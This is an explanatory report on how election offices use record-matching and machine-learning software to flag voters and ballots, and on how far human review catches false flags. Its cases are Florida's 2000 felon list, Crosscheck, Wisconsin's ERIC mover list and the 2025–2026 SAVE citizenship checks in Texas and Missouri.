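# Human review of automated decisions about who may vote and whose ballot counts

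## Where software affects the right to vote, and what human review means

Election offices use software to keep voter rolls, check identities at polling places, compare signatures on postal ballots and count votes. Much of this software simply matches records, taking a name and date of birth from one list and looking for them in another. Some of it uses machine learning, in which a program learns how to sort cases from a large set of examples. Both kinds make mistakes, and a mistake can keep an eligible person from voting or having their ballot counted. A common safeguard is human review, in which a person examines the software's output before or after it takes effect. How much this protects voters depends on when the reviewer looks and what they can do about a mistake.

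In November 2025, Anthony Nel, a 29-year-old voter in Denton County, Texas, opened a letter from his election office. It told him that "you might not be a United States citizen" and gave him 30 days to send proof, such as a copy of a passport or birth certificate. Nel is a citizen. The doubt came from SAVE, a federal service for checking immigration status. Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) covers its use on voter rolls. KERA News (2025) reported that voters who send nothing lose their registration after the 30 days, but can get it back at once by showing proof at the county office or a polling place.

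The system's result about Nel was an automated output, meaning any result a computer system produces about a voter or a ballot, whether by fixed rules, record matching or machine learning. It was also a flag, an output that marks a voter or ballot as suspect, and because Nel is eligible, it was a false flag. The letter and its 30-day period are an example of notice and cure, in which the office tells voters about a problem and gives them time to fix it before they lose their vote.

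### From registration to the count

When somebody applies to register to vote, the election office has to establish that the person qualifies and is not already registered. Software can help with both by comparing the application with other records. Indonesia, for instance, finds duplicate registrations by simple pattern matching, according to Juneja (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Electoral Management*, a survey for the intergovernmental body International IDEA. Other countries record fingerprints or faces at registration; 35% of the electoral bodies in a 2016 survey collected biometric data. The software that matches these prints or faces often uses machine learning. It turns each one into a string of numbers and searches the register for a string that is close enough, so a wrong match can make a new voter look like someone who has already registered.

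Once the entry exists, the office has to keep it correct through list maintenance, the routine correction of voter rolls, including the removal of people who have died, moved or are ineligible. A 2002 United States law requires every state to hold a single computerized list for federal elections, and lists of millions of names are too long to check by hand. *Algorithmic Elections* (Bender, 2022), a law review survey of election software, describes how a computer usually compares the roll with death notices, conviction records and recent address lists. Names are poor identifiers, since John Jones on the roll and John X. Jones in the driving-license file may be the same man or two different men. Software that tolerates small differences will find more true matches but also more false ones.

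These systems are usually easier to tell apart by what they compare and what happens to a voter whose records disagree than by their labels. For example, the Electronic Registration Information Center, a nonprofit that compares records for a group of US states, runs software that Juneja classes as machine learning and Bender describes as record linkage.

Another technique, outlier detection, looks for voter roll entries that are unlike the rest. In *AI and Core Electoral Processes*, Deepak P, Simoes and MacCarthaigh (2023) expect it to spread to voter lists, although they found little evidence of machine learning in list maintenance at the time. They also point out that it is easier to build a tool that finds people to remove than one that finds people to add, because software works on the data it has, and a voter roll contains outdated entries but not the eligible people whom the office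 left off.

The amount of this work depends on the country. AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic elections* (2022) explains that most European states keep population registers linked directly to the electoral roll. A person who moves registers with the new city, which informs the old one. The United States has no central body that tracks moves between states, and voters generally don't have to cancel an old registration before they leave, so somebody has to infer the move from other records.

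At the polling place, the question changes from whether a person may vote to whether they are the person on the list. A scanner can read the barcode or chip on an identity card without making any inference, but comparing a camera image of a face with a stored photograph requires one, and the result is a degree of resemblance rather than a yes or no. Juneja notes that biometric checks seldom fail, but that the failures may disproportionately affect people of color. If a voter's eligibility remains in doubt, some places offer a provisional ballot, which the voter casts that day and the election office counts only if the voter turns out to be eligible.

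Cameras can't check the identity of postal voters, so many US states compare signatures instead, and 33 states required this as of 2020. At least 29 counties, most or all of them among the country's largest, had software to do it. The software uses machine learning to measure features such as the width, height, symmetry and stroke direction of the signature on the envelope, compares them with signatures on file and produces a score. A signature passes if it scores above a set threshold, and the ballot is flagged if it scores below. Counties choose the threshold themselves, and Bender observes that the same degree of similarity can pass in one county and fail in another.

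The last point where software affects the vote is the count, when optical scanners read the marks on paper ballots. Most scanners use rudimentary software, but Juneja reports that newer versions based on machine learning have reached 99.984% accuracy in tests, which would still leave 16 misreadings in every 100,000. These errors differ from all the earlier ones because ballots are secret. Once a ballot has left its envelope, no office can ask the voter what he or she meant, so notice and cure is impossible and any check has to be on the count itself. In Norway, where some municipalities use scanners, an official at the elections directorate told AlgorithmWatch that ballots go through at least three counts, one or more of them by hand.

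### Outputs that decide and outputs that inform

A flag on a voter roll or ballot envelope either decides a question about a voter or starts the process of deciding it. For example, a registration may lapse, the election office may send a letter, or a ballot may go into a separate pile. Other outputs, such as turnout forecasts and chatbot answers, only provide information. A forecast may help an office decide how many ballots to print, but it does not single out a voter, and a chatbot's answer does not change anyone's registration.

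Software that only gives information can still keep people from voting. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, put common voter questions to seven AI chatbots and search tools. Its founder, Page Gardner, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Nobody can review each answer, because it reaches the voter's screen within moments of the question and the election office never sees it. People can test samples instead, as the nonprofit did with 151,872 answers by late October.

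With a flag, by contrast, there is a moment between the output and the loss of the vote, and somebody can use it.

### Who decides, the person or the machine

Election offices can divide the work between software and people in four ways. These differ in when a person gets involved and, just as much, in what happens if that person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
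|---|---|---|
| The machine decides alone | Nothing | The output takes effect |
| A person approves its result | Confirms or rejects an outcome that the machine proposes | The proposal waits |
| A person decides with its help | Weighs the output with other evidence and reaches a decision | The voter or ballot keeps its present status |
| A person looks only if the voter appeals | Examines the case after the voter objects | The output stands |

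The same software can fall into two rows at once. In many of the counties that use signature software, it accepts ballots without human review, and staff decide only on the ballots it flags. Other counties have staff verify every signature, whatever score the software gives it. These counties may all be using identical software, since Bender found that most bought it from the same company.

Approving a software result is easy to confuse with using software to help make a decision, because both happen at a screen. An official who sees the word "mismatch" and a button to confirm is approving a result. If the screen instead shows the signature on the envelope beside five older ones from the voter's file, and the official has to record a finding with a reason, then the official is deciding, and the software has only chosen which envelopes to bring up.

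Review on appeal shifts the work to the voter, who has to receive the letter, believe it is genuine, understand it and have the right document at hand. Bender notes that people mistake the postcards US states send to voters who may have moved for junk mail, or never get them. If a county in Texas sends a letter like Nel's before anyone there has looked into the flag, no one reviews the case unless the voter replies, and a voter who doesn't reply loses their registration.

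None of the three arrangements that involve a person guarantees meaningful review by itself. Meaningful review is human review by someone with the evidence, time, skill and authority to reach a different result. An official who can see that a database returned "not a citizen", but not when the database was last updated or whether the voter once showed a passport, has no basis for disagreeing with it. An official who can see the passport record still cannot act on it if instructed to cancel every registration on the list. Checking a signature requires some training in how one person's handwriting varies, and more than a few seconds.

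Even a reviewer with all of this may accept a machine's output without weighing it against other evidence. This tendency is called automation bias, and Bender identifies it as a common way for people to misuse software that works as designed.

### Why an accurate tool can be wrong about most of the people it flags

Reviewers also need to know how often a tool's flags are right, which its accuracy figure does not show. In an invented example, a roll has 1,000,000 voters, of whom 100 are ineligible. A tool catches 95% of the ineligible voters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the eligible ones. It therefore flags 95 ineligible voters and about 1,000 eligible ones, so only about 9% of its flags are right.

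| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Eligible | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,095 | about 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

The tool gives the right result for about 998,995 of the million voters, so it is 99.9% accurate. Yet of its 1,095 flags only 95 are correct. The share of flags that are correct is the tool's precision, and here it is about 9%. For every ineligible voter it finds, it casts doubt on ten or eleven eligible ones. The five ineligible voters without a flag are missed cases. (Technical works call the share that a tool does catch, 95% in this example, its recall.)

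Accuracy is close to useless as a measure here. A tool that never flagged anyone would be wrong about only 100 people in the million, so it would be 99.99% accurate and score higher than the tool that does flag people.

The low precision comes from the rarity of what the tool is looking for. If *p* is the share of voters who are ineligible, *c* the share of those whom the tool catches and *f* the share of eligible voters whom it wrongly flags, then

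precision = (*p* × *c*) / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When *p* is 0.0001, false flags far outnumber correct ones because even a tiny fraction of the 999,900 eligible voters is a lot of people. On a roll with 10,000 ineligible voters, the same tool produces 9,500 correct flags and 990 false ones, a precision of about 91%. Even an honest vendor test on a file with many ineligible names can therefore be a poor guide to the tool's precision on a roll with very few.

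An office can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold, the score at which software treats two records, signatures or faces as a match. Suppose a stricter setting cuts wrong flags in the first example to 0.01% of eligible voters but catches only 70% of the ineligible. The tool now produces about 170 flags, of which 70 are right, so precision rises to about 41%, but it misses 30 cases instead of five. Juneja suggests a similar cutoff for software that searches election results for fraud, looking only at areas where the model's estimated chance of fraud is above, say, 90%.

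The effect of a stricter matching threshold depends on whether a match counts for or against the voter. When software compares the voter roll with a list of deaths, a match counts against the voter, so a higher threshold produces fewer flags. When it compares signatures, a match counts in the voter's favor, so a higher threshold flags more valid ballots.

At the original setting, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of the 1,095 flags needs about 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work. A careful reviewer with good evidence will overturn roughly ten of every eleven flags. A reviewer who confirms every flag will remove about 1,000 eligible voters from the roll along with the 95 ineligible ones. The five missed cases stay on the roll either way, because they are among the 998,905 entries that the tool did not flag for review.

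## Matching voter lists in the United States: Crosscheck and Wisconsin's list of suspected movers

Before the 2000 presidential election, Florida's Division of Elections paid a private firm, DBT Online, to compare the voter roll with conviction records and list voters who might be felons without the right to vote. The software matched records by fixed rules, and the state chose loose ones. Last names needed only a 90% match, and first and middle names could match in either order, so Deborah Ann could match Ann Deborah. George Bruder, a vice president of the firm, testified that it had recommended stricter rules. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' report *Voting Irregularities in Florida During the 2000 Presidential Election* contains his testimony and the view of a lawyer at the Division, who wanted to include doubtful matches and "let the supervisors make a final determination."

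The plan relied from the start on human review by the supervisors who ran elections in Florida's 67 counties. But the law told them to remove everyone on the list unless they found the information to be wrong, so a supervisor who checked nothing would remove everyone. Bruder doubted that all the supervisors understood how the matching worked, and each county made up its own way of checking. Miami-Dade County gave listed voters 30 days to show that they were listed by mistake. Leon County set the same deadline, but told voters "We do not know if this list is accurate" and offered to help. Linda Howell, the supervisor in Madison County, received a letter about a felony conviction she did not have, and she decided not to use the list the state sent her in 2000.

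The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found that at least 812 of the 5,762 people on Miami-Dade's June 1999 list, or 14.1%, did not belong there. Of these, 327 had won appeals and the other 485 were identified later. More than 65% of the people on the list were African American, in a county where African Americans made up about 20% of the population. DBT Online had tested its method on 6,760 records and found only five errors, but it was looking for people the software had missed, so the test did not measure how many eligible voters the software had wrongly flagged. Appeals are also a poor measure, because they reveal only the errors that somebody contests. In two later cases, researchers found ways to count false flags without relying on complaints.

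### Crosscheck and the problem of coincidence

The Interstate Crosscheck Program, which Kansas ran from 2005, compared the voter rolls of its member states to find people registered in more than one of them. Each state received a list of its registrations that matched one in another member state on first name, last name and date of birth. The matching was simple and used no machine learning. In 2012 the program compared more than 45 million records and flagged over a million.

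Such a match usually means that one person moved and left an old registration behind, or that the records belong to two different people. It rarely means that somebody votes twice, which is a crime. Crosscheck's guide for member states recommended cancelling the earlier registration if the last four digits of the Social Security numbers also matched and the middle names were consistent. Indiana wrote much of this advice into law.

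A name and a full date of birth look like enough to identify a person, and any two people who share a name are very unlikely to share a birth date as well. But software that compares whole voter rolls checks every possible pair, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For 1,000 people with the same name, that makes 499,500. If they were born over a period of 60 years, they have about 21,900 possible birth dates, and if every date is equally likely, then

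499,500 / 21,900 ≈ 23

Among 1,000 people with the same name, about 23 pairs will share a birth date by chance, even if nobody is registered twice. Among 2,000, there will be about 91 such pairs, four times as many. If a matching program doubles in size, the number of coincidental matches should therefore far more than double.

Uneven birth dates add to the problem. Names go in and out of fashion, women named June tend to have June birthdays, and many women named Josefina were born on March 19, the name day. Allowing for this means replacing 1/21,900 with the sum of the squared probabilities of all the dates, which is larger whenever some dates are more likely than others.

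Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) used this reasoning in *One Person, One Vote* to estimate how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. For each name and year of birth in a national commercial voter file, they counted the pairs of votes with the same birthday and subtracted the number expected by chance. They left out records with a birthday on the first of the month, because election offices sometimes enter that date when they don't know the real one. In the remaining 104 million records they found 763,133 matching pairs. They attributed about 21,700 of these to double voting and the other 97% to different people with the same name and date of birth. Scaled up to all 129 million votes, the estimate came to about one double vote for every 4,000 votes cast.

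Even that estimate may be too high, because election offices sometimes credit a vote to the wrong person. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother, voting in South Carolina, had signed beside his old registration instead of her own. When the researchers compared Philadelphia's poll books with its electronic voter file, they found that the file recorded a vote for 1% of the registrations that nobody had used. At that rate, the national estimate would fall to about one in 13,000, and an error rate of 1.3% would account for nearly all the apparent double votes.

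### What happened to the matches in Iowa

The researchers also asked every state in Crosscheck for its 2012 list of matches. Only Iowa could provide one that showed whether the last four Social Security digits were known and whether they matched. Two different people with the same name and birth date have a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits, so comparing them nearly settles whether a pair is one person or two. Iowa's list had 100,140 pairs, and both states had the digits for 34,900 of them.

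| Use of the two registrations in 2012 | Digits agree (one person) | Digits differ (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both used to vote | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier one used | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the later one used, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither used | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |

Crosscheck's usefulness depends on what a flag is supposed to mean. A flag correctly indicated that somebody was registered twice about 74% of the time, but it was almost worthless as a sign of double voting, with seven cases in 34,900. Crosscheck obscured this difference in 2013 when it circulated a count of 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters."

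Following the advice to cancel the earlier registration would have impeded more than 300 legitimate votes for every double vote prevented. Among people who really were registered twice, 2,542 cast their only vote with the earlier registration. In the 2014 data, there were 2,018 such votes and nine double votes, a ratio of about 224 to one. Iowa's list is not a random sample of American voters, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that double voting may be rarer in it than elsewhere. Even with ten times as many double votes, the rule would still have put about 36 legitimate votes at risk for each one. These figures count votes at risk because some of these voters could have registered again in time.

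The rule fails because the earlier registration is often the current one. Some states record the date when a voter first registered, while others record the date of the latest change. Somebody who registers in one state in 2012, votes in another in 2014 and then moves back may have the old registration restored with its 2012 date. A rule that used only names and birth dates could have affected up to 3,154 more votes among the pairs with different digits, each cast by a person who shared a name and birthday with somebody else.

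An Iowa official who reviewed one of these flags could see both addresses, both registration dates and any middle name or suffix. For about a third of the pairs, the official could also compare the last four digits of the Social Security numbers. For the other 65%, at least one state didn't have those digits, and the official would have had to investigate to tell a good match from a bad one. Even when a match was certain, the official could only guess which address was current unless somebody contacted the voter. An official who carefully applied the date rule to one pair at a time would have cancelled the same 2,542 registrations as a computer applying it.

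Crosscheck ended because of poor data security. Roxana Hegeman of the Associated Press reported that it had been out of use since 2017, when an audit by the Department of Homeland Security found weaknesses. Florida officials had also exposed the partial Social Security numbers of 945 voters when responding to a records request. The ACLU of Kansas (2019), which sued on the voters' behalf, announced a settlement that December barring the program from resuming without new safeguards.

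Double registration is a real problem. Dahl, Engelberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-State Strategic Voting*, estimated that 3% of American voters are registered in two states and that about 317,000 people used this in 2020 to choose which state to vote in. An election office therefore has good reason to look for old registrations, as long as it can identify them reliably.

### Wisconsin's suspected movers

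The Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a nonprofit that matches records for a group of states, uses more data than Crosscheck did, adding driver's license records and the change-of-address forms that people file with the post office. In October 2017 it gave Wisconsin a list of 341,855 registered voters who seemed to have moved. The state's election commission sent each of them a postcard at the registered address, and 6,153 replied that they still lived there. The commission took the other 335,702 off the roll.

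Most states could not have done this, because the National Voter Registration Act, the federal law on removals, requires them to wait before removing suspected movers. In 2019 a court stopped Indiana from using Crosscheck data to remove voters immediately. Wisconsin is exempt from the act because it has long let people register on election day.

Some of the removed voters turned up to vote at the February 2018 primary. The commission then restored 12,133 registrations it had doubts about, and for the three remaining elections that year it printed separate poll books with the names of the other suspected movers. People on this list could vote by signing the book to certify that they still lived at their registered address, so each signature was evidence that a voter had been wrongly flagged as a mover.

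These poll books made an independent study possible. ERIC's agreement with its members forbids them to disclose its data, and Wisconsin had refused a request for the full list. But state law lets anyone inspect a poll book. For *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (2021), Huber, Meredith and colleagues requested copies from the 20 largest municipalities and a random sample of the smaller ones. They scanned the pages, extracted the registration numbers and looked them up in the statewide voter file from before and after the elections. They also used the file to include people who had voted by mail.

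Of the 60,145 suspected movers in the sample, 1,695 voted from the address that ERIC had marked as out of date. For the whole state, this came to about 9,000 people out of 259,650, or 3.5%. Including people who voted from the same address under a new registration number raises the figure to about 4%.

This is a minimum because the method can only detect people who voted. Someone who still lived at the flagged address but did not vote in any of the three elections looks the same as someone who had moved, and only about 41% of all registered voters in Wisconsin voted in any of the three under their existing number. Among the suspected movers who did vote, about 9% did so from the flagged address. The researchers treat this as the likely maximum share wrongly flagged, since voters who stay at an address are easier to trace than those who register elsewhere. This assumes that nonvoters were no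 more likely than voters to be wrongly flagged.

The 4% also excludes all mistakes that had already been corrected. The 6,153 people who answered the postcard were wrongly flagged too, and so, most likely, were the 12,133 whom the commission restored. Together with the 9,000 in the poll books, they make up about 8% of the original list. The postcard was the only notice most of these people received, and replies to it corrected less than a quarter of the known errors.

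Errors were more common among minority voters. Wisconsin does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from surnames and neighborhoods. About 2.7% of white suspected movers voted from the flagged address, compared with 6.5% of minority suspected movers. Differences in turnout don't explain this gap, because among suspected movers who voted, about 10% of white voters and more than 21% of Black voters did so from the flagged address. Apartment buildings and large households didn't explain it either, although the researchers had expected them to account for part of it because their addresses are easier to confuse. Huber and colleagues suspect that the cause is frequent moving, which makes it harder to tell which address is the latest, but they had no data on past moves to test this. The gap shrank by about a third when they compared voters only within the same municipality.

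A reviewer could have caught some of the errors by comparing the two records. The commission's staff later found cases where the records had different spellings of the same street, where only one had a unit number, or where the "new address" was a post office box. Other errors were not visible in the files. Some people had registered a car at a vacation home, a business or their child's college address, which creates the same record as moving there. The post office's file has no dates of birth, so a reviewer can't use it to rule out that a different person with the same name filed the form.

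The commission could not realistically have reviewed every flag carefully. At ten minutes each, the list would have taken about 57,000 hours, a year's work for nearly 30 people. But it could have sorted the flags by strength of evidence. The post office returned 83,743 of the postcards as undeliverable, which is at least some evidence that the person had moved. Another 251,959 people did not answer. The commission treated both groups alike, although Huber and colleagues point out that silence is much weaker evidence. They still recommend that states use ERIC, since most of the people it flagged had moved, but only as evidence that a voter *might* have moved.

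### Newer lists and newer measurements

No single system has replaced Crosscheck. ERIC does similar work and Wisconsin still belongs to it, but several states have left, including Ohio. In 2019 Wisconsin sent notices to another 200,000 or more suspected movers. This time the commission did not remove them right away. Opponents sued to force the removals, but the state supreme court ruled that the commission didn't have to make them. The Guardian's *Rightwing group nearly forced Wisconsin to purge thousands of eligible voters* draws on an analysis of state data that found voters in non-white and low-income ZIP codes were again more likely to be on the list.

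In the most recent measurement, *Measuring Mistakes*, Sweeney and Visnaw (2025) followed 158,857 registrations that Ohio listed for removal in June 2024, using snapshots of the voter roll up to the weekend before the November election. By then, between 1% and 1.5% of the people on the list were on the roll under the same name and address and had taken some action to be there. The figure was 6.3% in Trumbull County and 9% in the small city of Girard. As in Wisconsin, these figures are minimums, because they leave out eligible voters who never noticed the removal. Ohio's list consisted of people who, according to state records, had been inactive or gone from their address for at least four years, whereas ERIC's list for Wisconsin included people who had moved recently or only seemed to have. Ohio's lower statewide rate therefore doesn't mean that it had better software.

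The information a reviewer can look up also depends on the office's equipment. Voting Rights Lab's *Modernize Voter List Maintenance, Don’t Nationalize It* (2026) describes how North Carolina counties tried to resolve mismatches between voter records and other government databases by consulting further state data, but an election management system almost 30 years old hindered them.

In 2019, Ohio published its removal list of 235,000 names. Sweeney and Visnaw write that after a data analyst outside the government went through the names and reported errors, officials acknowledged that about 20% of the people should not have been on the list. No outside analyst could have checked ERIC's list for Wisconsin this way, because the membership agreement kept it secret.

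## The US citizenship check of voter rolls, 2025–2026

In 2025, American election offices began to compare whole voter rolls with federal citizenship records. Only citizens may vote in federal elections, but most states don't ask for proof when people register. Applicants declare that they are citizens, and a false declaration is a crime. The comparison uses Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), the system behind the letter to Anthony Nel in Texas. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs it. Like Crosscheck, SAVE matches records, but its mistakes are harder for voters to correct because a suspected noncitizen has to find a document proving citizenship, while Wisconsin voters suspected of having moved could sign a poll book and vote.

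The government created SAVE in 1987 so that agencies paying benefits could check an immigrant's status. Friedman and Orey (2026) explain in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* that election offices could also use it but rarely did. Each search cost money, covered one person and required an immigration number from the Department of Homeland Security, which election offices seldom have. SAVE also returned nothing on citizens born in the United States.

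In March 2025, President Trump ordered the department to give states free access to citizenship data, and USCIS had 30 days to rebuild the system. USCIS dropped the fees, let offices upload thousands of records at once and connected SAVE to Social Security Administration records, which cover most Americans. Offices could now search with a full Social Security number or its last four digits. The official announcement in May called the system "a single, reliable source" for checking citizenship, according to the Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025). In June, David Jennings, a senior USCIS official, told a group of activists that the agency had tested the new version and released it within two weeks, according to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, which obtained a recording of the call. By October 2026, 101 election offices in 29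 states had signed up.

### Why SAVE flags naturalized citizens

Most of the known mistakes involve people who were born abroad and later became citizens, and they result from the order in which SAVE searches its databases. Immigrants often receive a Social Security number years before they naturalize, so the Social Security Administration lists them as noncitizens. When they become citizens, the Department of Homeland Security has a record of it, but the Social Security file may still list them as noncitizens.

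The new citizen registers to vote, and the state later uploads the voter's name, date of birth and Social Security number. SAVE first checks the Social Security file, which still lists the voter as a noncitizen. It then searches other databases, including the department's own, which contains the naturalization record. But searching the department's records requires the person's immigration number, which the voter never had to give the election office and SAVE can't always work out from the other details. If SAVE doesn't find the newer record, it relies on the old one and flags the voter to the state.

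The Social Security Administration has confirmed in a letter, which Fair Elections Center's *Voting Rights Project* obtained during a lawsuit, that its data are not reliable for checking citizenship. Some people have no up-to-date record anywhere. A child can become a citizen automatically when a parent naturalizes, and a child born abroad to American parents can be a citizen from birth, without anyone applying for a certificate. Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?* reports that state election chiefs warned the department in December 2025 of other groups at risk, including older Americans and married women who had changed their names.

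An official who repeats the search with the same details will usually get the same wrong answer. To catch the mistake, a reviewer needs other evidence, such as an immigration number, a passport record or the voter's paperwork.

### The review that the federal agreement requires

States that use SAVE to check voter rolls sign an agreement with the federal government. The March 2026 *Memorandum of Agreement* between the Department of Homeland Security and North Carolina's election board sets out what must happen after a SAVE result before a voter can lose their registration.

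If the automated search returns anything other than "U.S. citizen," the board must request a second check ("additional verification"), which may require a different identifying number or scanned immigration documents. If the second check doesn't confirm citizenship, the board may not deny or cancel the registration until it has notified the voter and given them "a meaningful opportunity to respond" with proof. Voters can also use the state's normal appeals process, and they must have the chance to get USCIS to correct their records before the decision is final.

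This is a real chain of review, and the second check makes sense because it can use evidence that the first search lacked. But election offices seldom have immigration numbers, so an office may have to write to the voter for one before it can complete the check that was meant to show whether a letter was necessary. The wording also weakens the duty to run the second check. The check is compulsory whenever SAVE requires one, but a state that hasn't requested one must still send the notice, and it could argue that the notice was enough.

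The review clauses don't set a number of days for the voter's reply or require anyone to check evidence the state already has, such as driver's license files. The department last revised the agreement's template in June 2025, some months before Texas and Missouri acted on their first results, but those states may have signed different wording.

### Texas sends the list to its counties

By September 2025, Texas had uploaded its entire roll of more than 18 million voters. In late October, during early voting for state and local elections, Secretary of State Jane Nelson announced that SAVE had found 2,724 potential noncitizens, or about one in every 6,600 voters on the roll.

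Nelson's office sent the names to the counties without reviewing them. Its staff told county officials to investigate and to write to any voters whose citizenship they couldn't confirm, but gave little guidance on how to investigate. Some officials learned from colleagues on an email list that their county had any flagged voters. A member of Nelson's staff told one of these officials that she had been directed not to mention the lists because the counties were busy with early voting.

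The state government had good evidence of citizenship. The Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licenses, requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting one. Nelson's office had not compared the list with those records, as The Fulcrum also reported, and it didn't tell the counties to do so. Several county officials said they hadn't thought to ask the department. Those who did ask often got a quick answer. Potter County learned that three of its nine flagged voters had already shown proof, and in neighboring Randall County one in five had a US passport.

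Other counties only sent letters. Denton County, where Nel lives, had 84 flagged voters. Twelve sent proof of citizenship, including Sofia Minotti, who was born in Argentina and became a citizen years ago. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and election workers had registered them anyway. The county had no clear answer about the other 58. Frank Phillips, who runs elections there, followed the state's instructions and removed everyone who missed the deadline. "My gut feeling is more of these are citizens than not," Phillips said.

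SAVE's precision in Denton County was 86% if all 58 were noncitizens and 17% if all were citizens. As with Wisconsin's postcards, the lack of replies made it impossible to tell which figure was closer to the truth. But the 14 forms were in the county's files, and a clerk could have read them without writing to anyone.

The consequences of a flag also varied by county. Dee Wilcher, a clerk in Anderson County, gave more chances to voters who didn't reply instead of removing them. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune asked all 177 counties with flagged voters what they had found, and 97 had data from license records or letters. In those counties, more than 5% of the flagged voters had proved to be citizens. That share can only rise as more people reply.

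Reports differ on how many of the 97 flagged voters in Travis County, which includes Austin, had already proved their citizenship to the Department of Public Safety. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that the county learned in December 2025 that 11 had. The Washington Times (2026) gives the number as 65, citing a filing in which the county urged the federal government to stop using SAVE on voters. The filing may reflect a fuller search, but neither account explains the difference. At least 11% of the county's flags were false by the lower figure, and at least 67% by the higher one.

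### Missouri suspends voters before checking

Missouri began more cautiously, using SAVE to check about 6,000 voters whom state officials already had some reason to doubt. Narrowing the search this way should normally raise precision, because a larger share of the people checked will be ineligible. But many naturalized citizens may show the same signs of possible noncitizenship, such as an old license record, and SAVE is most often wrong about naturalized citizens.

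In early November 2025, a USCIS official wrote to Missouri and four other states to say that some of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens, and sent corrected results. Missouri then sent its counties lists based on the corrected data. The lists for seven of the ten most populous counties alone contained more than 1,200 names. The state said it would verify the names, but told county officials to change the voters' status in the meantime so that they could not vote.

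County officials found mistakes almost at once. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, pulled the registration forms of the 74 people on the county's list. The second form she looked at had the initials of one of her employees, who had helped the man register at his naturalization ceremony. On a group call, clerks from other counties said they had found neighbors and colleagues on their lists. The election board in the city of St. Louis, on its attorney's advice, did not change any flagged voter's status. About 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state House that there were better ways to find noncitizens.

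In January 2026, the state sent out revised lists and told the counties to restore the voters it had flagged by mistake. Boone County's list fell from 74 names to 33, a drop of 55%. In St. Louis County, which is separate from the city, the list fell from 691 names to 133, a drop of 81%.

Much of this came from new data. When Missouri's election integrity director asked why a voter's result had changed from noncitizen to citizen between two searches, USCIS replied that it had gained access to passport records since the first search. Nel, too, had a passport when Texas flagged him. A reviewer who knew that SAVE didn't yet include passport records would have had good reason to wait, or to ask the voter for a passport, before suspending anyone.

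The clerks' objections also mattered, but whether a clerk recognized a voter was a matter of luck. A voter whom nobody in the office had met, and whose form had no helpful initials, stayed suspended until the lists changed. Zuzana Kocsisova of St. Louis, a citizen since 2019, first learned from a reporter that SAVE had flagged her.

| | North Carolina's agreement | Texas | Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|
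| Check before writing to the voter | A second SAVE check | None by the state; some counties looked at license records | Clerks checked their own files; the state got newer SAVE results |
| Voter's chance to respond | Required before denial, with no set number of days | 30 days | 90 days, planned for those left on the list after the state's review |
| Voter's status in the meantime | Registration continues | Registration continues | Unable to vote |

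A spokesperson for Denny Hoskins, Missouri's secretary of state, said state law lets officials change a voter's status during an investigation. The laws she cited don't directly address citizenship. When reporters asked Hoskins whether it was a problem to suspend voters before verifying the flags, he called that a "good point."

### Who was supposed to check

Officials at each level of government left the checking to someone else. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division in charge of SAVE, acknowledged that it can't always find the latest information on people born abroad. But he described SAVE as a tool for states, and said that when it can't confirm somebody's citizenship, "now it's up to you to determine" whether that person stays on the roll. Nelson's spokesperson in Texas said her office hadn't reviewed the results because it isn't an investigative agency. The work went to the counties,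 many of which didn't know how to investigate and asked the voters.

Each of these positions is reasonable by itself, because USCIS doesn't run elections, a secretary of state's office has no detectives, and a county clerk can't search federal files. But together they meant that a flag from a federal database could lead to a cancelled registration without any official weighing evidence about the voter. Chris McGinn, who heads the association of Texas county election officials, passed on the clerks' complaints about the lack of help and said the state didn't respond. McGinn concluded that checking SAVE's findings was not a priority for the state.

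The state was probably best placed to do the check, because it had the license records and could have compared all 2,724 names with them in a single run before any county opened its list. Counties have other evidence, such as the original registration forms, and their staff may remember the voter. If the state had compared the records and the counties had then looked at the forms, they would have cleared many citizens and confirmed some noncitizens without sending them a letter, and only the remaining voters would have had to prove their citizenship.

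### How many flags are right

The government has published how many voters SAVE flagged as potential noncitizens, but not what share of them were actually noncitizens. In its September 2026 application to the Supreme Court, it reported that the new version of SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states since May 2025 and flagged 28,635, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). That is about one voter in 2,300.

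The best independent estimate comes from a study that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published on December 7, 2026. In four jurisdictions with detailed data, at least one in five voters flagged by SAVE was a citizen, as Nissenbaum (2026) reported in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*. According to Stella (2026), in *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*, SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked, and 22% of those flagged were citizens. The think tank believes the true share is probably higher. At those rates, SAVE flags about 180 of every million voters, and at least 40 of them are citizens.

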